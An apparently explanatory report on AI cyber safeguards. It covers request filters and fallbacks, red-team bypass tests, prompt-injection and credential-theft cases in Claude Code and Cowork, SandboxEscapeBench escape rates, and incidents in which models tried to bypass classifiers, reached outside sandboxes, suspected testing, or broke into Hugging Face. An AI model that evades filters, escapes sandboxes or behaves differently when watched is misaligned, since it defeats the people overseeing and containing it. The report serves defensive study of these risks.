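AISI's finding is especially relevant to unauthorized replication, because an agent trying to take over a machine for a copy of itself can choose a badly protected one. If Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking weak networks, then withholding cyber training did little to prevent this, even though it may have left Opus 5 less able to break through strong defences. However, AISI gave the agent a starting point inside the network, so the tests don't show how well it would get in from outside.

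### How much did the missing training matter?

A clean experiment would train two versions of one model, with and without cyber tasks, and compare them. Anthropic's releases allow only rougher comparisons.

The more informative comparison is between models that all lacked targeted cyber training. These include Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, a cheaper model whose cyber skill Anthropic also attributes to its general capabilities. The table gives ExploitBench results, with the average number of flags taken from runs in which the software encouraged the model to continue.

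| Model | Targeted cyber training | Average flags out of 16 | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | No | 4.18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | No | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | No | 10.14 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | Not stated | 10.80 | 132 |

The difference in average flags between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is about seven times the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic avoided training both Opus models on cyber tasks, so that choice can't explain the rise from one to the other. Anthropic attributes the rise to general improvement, including in programming, which is the obvious explanation.

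Opus 5 even did about as well as Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags in an earlier round of ExploitBench with fewer trials, and got some result from 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets. Three months later, Opus 5 was slightly ahead on both measures. Mythos Preview still wrote complete exploits more often, with 12 to Opus 5's four in OSS-Fuzz and 70.8% to 52.4% in Firefox. Withholding cyber training seems to have delayed the arrival of these skills in a widely available model, by months for finding flaws and by longer for exploiting them.

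It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 comes from cyber training. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it came out in June, so it might write better exploits just because it is more capable in general. Results in other technical fields count somewhat against that explanation. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 5 made one demanding program run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. Opus 5 also passed 80.9% of the difficult tests in a task to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), compared with 85.3% for Mythos 5. Since Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at this work but falls well short at exploits, its training probably lacked something specific to exploits, and practice at cyber tasks is a good candidate.

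The cyber chapter of Opus 5's system card doesn't describe what cyber training Mythos 5 received. If Mythos 5 received a lot, the gap between the two models' scores may show roughly how much such training adds. If it received little, some other difference must explain the gap, and withholding the training from Opus 5 achieved even less than the scores suggest.

Anthropic ran all the tests in the main comparison and developed the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests itself. It also had a reason to welcome a clear gap, which would help justify giving Opus 5 less restrictive classifiers than Fable 5. AISI, the outside tester, found a smaller difference. The scores are not upper limits, because Anthropic ran ExploitBench without special software to improve the results, and a determined attacker might work harder to get the most from the model.

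Anthropic restricted only cyber training, not coding, and cyber ability still rose as programming improved. This result is not direct evidence of what would happen if a developer limited programming too. If Opus 5 became good at finding flaws through practice at debugging, withholding that practice might have kept the skill down, but it would also have left Opus 5 unable to do much of the software work people use it for.

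### Later models

Anthropic's next top models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, widened the gap again. Anthropic reports that both matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. But Opus 5's own cyber skills were by then far beyond those of Opus 4.8. Keeping one model a fixed distance behind another offers less protection as both improve.

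In September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the first Opus model to launch with cyber safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Its stated reason was that stricter safeguards are one way to prevent the misuse of more powerful models. The training descriptions for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) don't mention avoiding cyber tasks. Anthropic may still have avoided them in training, but it no longer relied on weaker cyber skills to justify lighter filters for Opus 5.5.

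## Can filters block dangerous coding requests and let ordinary ones through?

A request-level restriction is meant to stop people from using a model's coding skill for attacks without reducing the skill itself. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are the best-documented example. In published tests, they stopped nearly all attempts to get help with an attack. But attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so a stricter filter also interrupts more legitimate work.

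### Two checks and a weaker model

Anthropic screens traffic to Opus 5 in two stages. First, a probe examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model reviews it and decides whether to block it, taking the probe's output into account. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

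A developer can run an oversensitive probe on every request and a more careful second model on the small share that the probe flags. In a hypothetical example, the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the second model then blocks 98% of the flagged harmful requests and 5% of the flagged harmless ones. The two stages together block 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of harmful requests and 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of harmless ones.

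Even so, most blocked requests could be harmless, because harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, this filter would block about 970 of them along with 4,995 harmless ones, so about 16% of blocked requests would be harmful.

Anthropic's own apps send flagged cyber requests by default to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model with its own safeguards, instead of refusing them outright. Developers using the API have to turn this fallback on. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its filters on performs about as well at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, because the filters so consistently send those tasks to Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers the filter therefore gains little over someone who uses Opus 4.8 from the start.

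The checks cover what the user types as well as files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. For the agent that reconciles invoices, this might help if a dishonest supplier hid attack instructions in an invoice. It could also cause a false alarm if a security company's honest invoice described a break-in test it had carried out.

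### Where the line runs

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do this kind of work.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of a container | Block for general users |
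| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testing is the clearest case of legitimate work that overlaps with criminal work. A company hires testers to break into its systems, and they gain access, move from machine to machine and write exploits just as criminals do. Anthropic writes that context separates the two: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Requests rarely include proof of either, and an attacker can lie about both.

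Finding flaws is also useful to both defenders and attackers. Defenders need to find a flaw before they can fix it, while attackers can build exploits from public reports of flaws or from the patches that fix them. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic tried to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. This rule is difficult for a classifier to apply because it may not be clear how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

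Opus 5 has a simpler rule. Its filter lets anyone search for flaws in source code (the text that programmers write) but not in compiled programs (the machine instructions produced from that text). The reasoning is that people who maintain software have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The filter also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

This rule separates attackers from defenders imperfectly. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software, which includes the Linux kernel and most of the code in major browsers, so Opus 5 could help a skilled attacker find flaws in it. A hospital, meanwhile, might want to check a device whose manufacturer keeps the source code secret, which would mean searching the compiled program. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for such searches, but blocks the searches anyway.

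Anthropic allows source-code searches, arguing that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same information. In September 2026 it applied the same rule to Fable 5.1, which has considerably stronger cyber skills than Opus 5.

### How much ordinary work the filters interrupt

Anthropic lets through only requests that look clearly safe, deliberately blocking some that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". The margin limits the damage from some bypasses, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may only reach requests that pose little danger. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

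Anthropic expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. To test this, it ran each model five times on each of the 74 difficult programming tasks in FrontierBench and counted how often the filters intervened. The results support the estimate.

| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model that the filters flagged | 42% | 5% |
| Runs in which they flagged at least one call | 26% | 4% |

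By these figures, Opus 5's filters flagged about 88% fewer calls and interrupted about 85% fewer runs. The benchmark consists of legitimate work, so a user would consider nearly all of these flags false alarms.

The 42% covers all of Fable's filters together, though, including those for biology and some kinds of AI development. FrontierBench includes computational biology and work on graphics processors, which could have set off those filters, and Anthropic doesn't say which filter caused which flags. The tasks are also more specialised than everyday programming, so most users probably saw fewer interruptions.

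Filters seem to disrupt long jobs most. Flagged calls made up 42% of Fable 5's calls but all came from 26% of its runs, so those runs must have been longer than average. This makes sense, because every call is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one call in 1,000 at random, an agent that made 300 calls would have about a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once. A flagged request can also trigger the filter again for as long as it stays in the conversation.

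Each fallback gives part of the job to a weaker model, which may be one reason Fable 5 scored below Opus 5 on this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a safety filter on the same tasks. OpenAI's filters could be more precise, or just less strict.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, a test in which the model gets a compiled program and its manual and must write new source code that behaves the same way. This is probably because the task resembles reverse engineering, which attackers also do.

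Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber filter raises false alarms more often than some of its other filters. When a filter blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request if the reason was biology, frontier AI development or an attempt to copy the model's reasoning, but not if the reason was cyber. It chose to charge for those three categories because they had its lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026.

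The filters have become more precise. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's filters blocked much less defensive security programming than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic made them more cautious because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills. Anthropic still tells people who use Fable models for routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

### How many attacks get through

Anthropic measures coverage as the share of harmful examples that the filters flag. Opus 5's filters did nearly as well on this measure as Fable 5's. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters "fully saturate" the test, meaning they scored at or near the maximum. This is a good result, but the test can no longer measure further improvement, and Anthropic both wrote it and trained the filters. The test also shows little about how well the filters catch attackers who try to avoid detection.

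Robustness tests measure how well the filters hold up against attempts to get past them. In Anthropic's own test, a model without safeguards acts as the attacker and can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. The tasks include ransomware, data theft and self-replication, and the attacker's success rate was "very low" against Opus 5. Three outside companies under contract to Anthropic also tried to get past the filters.

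| Tester | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | One task completed in about 100 hours | More than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours; four sessions ended in a working exploit, none of them produced by Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | No tasks completed in about 16 hours | No usable attack from more than 6,700 prompts |
| Gray Swan (automated) | No tasks completed, with 150 attempts at each | No working exploits in 24 scenarios; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

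The two columns are not directly comparable because the effort and some of the tasks differed. Trajectory Labs sought exploits from Fable 5.1 for publicly documented flaws, so even a success would have given an attacker little new.

None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported the same result for Fable 5 after its own staff, outside companies and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours testing it before launch. But Anthropic doesn't expect any model to resist every bypass.

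A determined attacker can also try more often than a tester. If 150 independent attempts at a task all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, and at that rate another 150 such attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. However, the developer can limit the number of attempts by watching for repeated failures and closing the account.

### Access for verified users

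Developers have begun to check users separately because a request doesn't show who is asking. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, which shipped with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the program invited applications from security professionals who wanted to use the model for legitimate work such as vulnerability research and penetration testing.

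For Opus 5, the programme removes the blocks on finding and verifying vulnerabilities. Enterprise customers can also apply to use the model for penetration testing. A freelance tester with a client's full permission may therefore still have to use Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users face fewer restrictions on defensive work.

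Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly, giving it only to selected organisations rather than filtering requests from the public. These organisations, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, used the model to find and fix flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. SC Media reported that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos before Fable 5's release in June. Attackers without access can't search for a way past a filter, but everyone else outside the programme can't use the model for anything.

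Fable 5's filters were meant to reduce that drawback. Access to the less restricted Mythos models has since widened. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through the expanded Cyber Verification Program. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches for a person to review. That product works more like a tool-level restriction, because customers get one function and not the whole model.

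When developers verify users instead of judging each request, the risk is that someone will misuse an approved account. A criminal who steals an approved user's login gets the same access as the user, and so does a dishonest employee. Developers therefore still need to monitor what verified users do.

### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions in each operation.

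The operators divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, and they did not tell Claude the real purpose. They relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools and wrote little malware. Many steps therefore resembled ordinary programming or routine security testing. A filter that judged each request separately would have had to also block a lot of legitimate work to stop them.

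A filter that covers the whole session has a better chance of catching the attack, because the steps together may look suspicious even if no single step does. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks when training its newer classifiers, which should help, though it has not published a test against a campaign of this kind. If the work is spread over many sessions or accounts, the developer has to compare activity between them. In this case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated and banned the accounts, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

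The campaign also shows the limits of blocking requests to write exploits. An attacker who uses existing tools needs help running them, interpreting the results and choosing the next step. Any capable agent can give that help, and the same skills are useful to a system administrator.

### Models that no filter covers

These filters run on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them and can retrain it if it still refuses dangerous requests, and the developer has no account to close. If someone stole a proprietary model's weights, or the model copied them out itself, that copy would also run without a filter.

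How much a filter matters depends on how good the freely available models are. Anthropic found that weaker models could match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which releases the weights of its Kimi K2 models. A filter matters more for difficult exploits that only the strongest proprietary models can write.

That advantage shrinks with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious then, but it would rate zero on Anthropic's proposed severity scale today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. As open-weight models improve, more of what the filters block will become available elsewhere, so a filter mainly gives defenders time to fix their software first.

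Filters can also catch some misbehaviour that no user asked for, since the probe monitors the model's activity as well as the request. But they work only where the developer has turned them on. Anthropic acknowledged that several incidents during cyber tests in 2026 happened without its production classifiers, which would have added a layer of defence.

A model may try to get around filters that block its task. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found that the model occasionally tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

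## How well does a sandbox hold an agent that can run code?

A sandbox works regardless of anyone's intentions, so it can stop some thefts that a filter would miss. The weak point in commercial products with published failures was usually the software around the isolation, such as network rules and project settings. But the strongest models can now break out of containers that have known flaws, so developers have to configure and update a sandbox carefully.

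### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox can limit processes (running programs) as well as files, network connections and credentials. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes that do all this on an ordinary computer. Code in the sandbox can access only the folders that the user shares with it and has no network connection by default. Any connections the user allows go through a proxy, a program that passes traffic only to approved addresses.

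The proxy can also add a secret key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The code can then use an online service without having access to the key, so the code can't leak it. Because the code runs on a separate Linux system, it also can't interfere with other programs on the user's computer.

Sandboxes differ in how much separates the code from the rest of the machine. Ordinary containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code that breaks that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a minimum, with a container inside it.

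### Reasoning outside, code inside

A developer can sandbox the whole agent or only the code it runs. Willison keeps the agent's software outside the sandbox and sends its commands in. The agent then can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and people can more easily check what crosses the sandbox's boundary.

This design comes closest in practice to restricting an agent's coding without restricting its reasoning. The model can still read, plan and answer as usual, while its programs run where they can do little damage.

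Anthropic adopted a similar design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, after first running the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The original design had a security advantage, because no program outside the virtual machine could authorize a command to run without protection. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still talk to the user and help fix the problem. It judged that the change had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controlled which files and addresses the code could reach.

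As with Codex, the sandbox doesn't always restrict tools connected from elsewhere. Anthropic moved some of Cowork's connectors, which link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine because they had to work with programs on the user's computer. Company administrators decide which ones to allow.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its main agent products.

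| | Claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A container on Anthropic's servers | A sandbox on the user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files | Temporary files for one session | Can read files, but write only in the project folder | Only folders the user shares |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Shell commands that need approval | Which folders to share |
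| Main drawback | Can't work directly on the user's files | Relies on the user's attention and expertise | Takes longer to start, and hides activity from security software |

Claude.ai's container poses the least risk to users because it has no access to their computers. Anthropic's main concern there is protecting its own systems and keeping customers' sessions separate. The container uses gVisor, software that handles many of the requests a program would otherwise make directly to the machine's kernel.

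Claude Code needs more access because programmers want it to work on their own projects. Anthropic could expect most of them to understand a shell command before approving it, but it couldn't expect this of Cowork's users, so it gave Cowork a boundary that works even if they don't understand commands. Users can also share a folder in a mode that lets Claude change files but not delete them.

Stronger isolation can make attacks harder to detect. Many companies run security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, and this software can't detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs later, but that doesn't let them stop an attack in progress.

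Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that security researchers had shown how Cowork could also break out of its virtual machine and access files on a Mac. Anthropic partially mitigated the problem.

### Why users stop checking

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user for approval before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

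Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write in the project folder without asking permission but blocks network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%, so programmers could give each remaining request more thought.

Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. This approach works only if they notice that something is going wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in teams.

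A model can do some of the checking instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether a command may run. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

Such misses happen partly because the text of a command may not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears old files before rebuilding a program. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the program's source code in another. A user or classifier that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

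Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that checks a command's effects instead. It works in four steps:

1. Save the current state of the agent's container.
2. Run the command there, and record which files it changes, which sensitive files it reads and which network connections it attempts.
3. Give a separate model a short report of these effects, which it compares with the user's task.
4. Keep the changes if the model approves, or restore the saved state and tell the agent why.

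The table shows how often tasks ended in harm. SABER contains ordinary programming requests that can go wrong, for example by leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext hides the harmful behaviour inside a tool that an ordinary command runs.

| Approval system | SABER, 682 tasks | YoloFS-Ext, 102 dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Six existing systems | 14.8% to 21.2% | 35.3% to 94.1% |

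Caper also blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and YoloFS-Ext and ran each task once, so other tests might show a smaller advantage. The large gap on YoloFS-Ext still makes sense, because systems that read only the command are unlikely to detect harm hidden elsewhere.

Caper can undo changes inside its container, but it can't take back data that has left. It therefore runs commands with the network off, so its approval method needs a sandbox.

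### A theft the user asked for

In February 2026, during a security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

Claude is much better at resisting harmful instructions that it finds in files or on websites. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who planted such instructions succeeded against Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The comparison with the phishing test is rough, because that test took place before Opus 4.7 came out. But Anthropic's defences depend heavily on what the user wants, and in that test the harmful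 instruction came from the user.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would reliably stop this theft. A network rule could block the upload, or a file rule could stop the agent from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, so the network rule is particularly important there.

Limiting the model's coding skill would have done little to prevent the theft, which took only a few simple commands. Replacing the shell with fixed functions could have prevented it, as long as none of those functions could send data to an address the model chose.

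### What an approved address allows

Network rules can also fail when an allowed address can be used in ways the developer didn't intend. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed that traffic. An outside report showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a file in the user's shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

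Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there. Suppose the invoice agent needs a file-sharing service to download invoices. If the company approves the service's address, the agent may also be able to upload payment records to someone else's account on the same service.

Anthropic fixed the problem by checking the account as well as the destination. The proxy now passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the access token issued for that Cowork session. A company could apply the same idea to other services, but it would have to know which functions each service offers and keep its rules up to date.

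Anthropic had written the proxy itself. In May 2026, it said that established components such as gVisor and the hypervisor had been dependable. Other flaws also came from newer software. In three cases reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

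Other companies' agents have had security flaws too. In 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents. Contestants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent, and persuading a model to produce forbidden text didn't count. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, although the developers already knew about several of them.

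### Files that leave the sandbox

An agent can affect the computer outside its sandbox without breaking out, by writing a file that a program outside will later run or trust. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found this problem in most of the boundary failures they reproduced in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

For example, the invoice agent might save its results as a spreadsheet containing a macro, a small program that runs inside the spreadsheet. If a clerk opens the file on an ordinary computer and enables the macro, it runs outside the sandbox with the clerk's access to files and the network.

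Programmers face this risk more often because their tools run many things automatically. Cohen and colleagues group the failures into four classes:

- A sandbox allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, and its developer has left something off the list.
- Project settings can start programs, and software outside the sandbox acts on settings that the agent has changed.
- A tool approves a command because its name sounds safe, without checking the options that change what it does.
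- The agent can send instructions to a background program that has more access than the agent does.

Other evidence suggests that lists of forbidden commands are unreliable. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public software projects, in which a language model looked for ways around them and the researchers tested its suggestions. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything its author forgets stays blocked. However, the flaws in Cowork's proxy and in commands approved by name show that such a list can still allow too much.

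The developers fixed five of the seven problems in the series. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower severity, reasoning that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That makes an attack less likely, but programmers often open projects that strangers wrote. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against these attacks, and their findings don't show how often such attacks occur.

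Stronger isolation wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because even a perfect virtual machine has to let the agent's work out for anyone to use it. It is safer to treat the agent's files as untrusted. Software outside the sandbox can ask for approval before running anything the agent has written, or run it under the same limits as the agent.

### Can a model break out?

SandboxEscapeBench, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests whether a model can escape from a container. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, which adds a second layer of protection. The model gets a shell in the container and instructions to escape, but it doesn't know which weakness the container has. To succeed, it has to read a secret stored in the virtual machine, outside the container.

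Of the benchmark's 18 tasks, four involve software that manages groups of containers, eight the software or settings that run a container, and six the kernel. Marchand and colleagues built a publicly known type of weakness into each task. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need, and estimated that those at levels 1 and 2 would take under 30 minutes.

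Each model made five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table shows how often five of the models escaped.

| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19% to 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9% to 24% |

The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which involve common mistakes such as giving a container too many privileges or leaving its control software exposed. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. None of the original models escaped at level 4 or 5.

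Smaller models often managed the simplest escapes but did much worse when they had to adapt an exploit or combine several steps. Limiting a model's coding and hacking skills would therefore probably help most against difficult escapes. Developers can prevent the easy ones by configuring containers correctly, without making the model less capable.

Five attempts are too few to show that a model can't do a task. A model with a 45% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all five about 5% of the time. Many attempts in this test cost only about $1, so running more would be cheap.

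### Larger budgets and newer models

Across the benchmark as a whole, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model and tasks. Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, until success approaches 100%. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds 20% of the time with 100,000 tokens and 35% with a million would succeed about 50% of the time with ten million.

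This pattern is an average over many different weaknesses. A model may make no progress on a given weakness until it has enough tokens to complete the whole escape. A model's failure to escape on a small token budget therefore doesn't show that the sandbox would hold it on a larger budget.

Telling a model which weakness to look for also helped, especially on small budgets. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little. Keeping a sandbox's design secret may therefore slow some models down, but the flaws would still need to be fixed.

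The original results soon went out of date. Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out, escaped at least once in every task, including those at levels 4 and 5. Some of the improvement may come from the larger budget rather than a better model.

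Mythos Preview escaped on some attempts but not all. The table shows how often the newer models failed to escape and how many of those failures involved a sandbox crash.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

If each model made the full 90 attempts, Mythos Preview escaped about 84% of the time and the others about two-thirds. Crashes happened when the models broke their own sandboxes while attempting an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. The scores may therefore understate the models' skill, but the crashes also show that a difficult escape attempt can be conspicuous.

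These rates don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-maintained commercial sandbox. The researchers planted a weakness in every container, gave the models a shell and did not try to detect or stop them. They also didn't test escapes from virtual machines. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a poorly configured or outdated container, and weaker evidence about gVisor or a hypervisor.

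But even people who specialise in sandboxes can leave openings. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended ways out. In two, a model used default login details the researchers had left in the virtual machine. Escapes have also happened outside benchmarks, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Does a model use an opening when it finds one?

SandboxEscapeBench is meant to measure ability, but a model's willingness also affects its score. GPT-5.2 at first refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92.3% of its failed attempts it gave up before running out of tokens. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. GPT-5.2's low score may therefore partly reflect reluctance, which a different prompt or further training could change.

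Anthropic has tested more directly whether a model is inclined to go outside its sandbox, by deliberately weakening a sandbox and measuring how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports the November 2026 results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Model | Scenarios in which it reached outside |
|---|---|
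| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, though it was no worse at cyber tasks. Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. In another test, it found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results when searching for flaws in Firefox. A developer can apparently make a model much less inclined to leave a sandbox even as it gets better at finding flaws.

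A model may also leave a sandbox because someone asks it to. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes an earlier version of the model that escaped at a simulated user's request during a test and leaked information in the process. In later testing by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 used a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity.

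The low rate for Mythos 5.2 may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

As with replication, a low rate adds up over many opportunities. If a model had a 3.1% chance of taking each opening, independently of the others, the chance that it would take at least one would be about 27% over ten openings and 96% over 100. Openings should be much rarer in ordinary use than in a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose, but how rare depends on the people who configure and update the sandbox being used.

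## What did the Hugging Face incident show about sandboxes?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through an internal service that did. The service supplied software packages, and OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to it because agents often need to install packages to do coding work.

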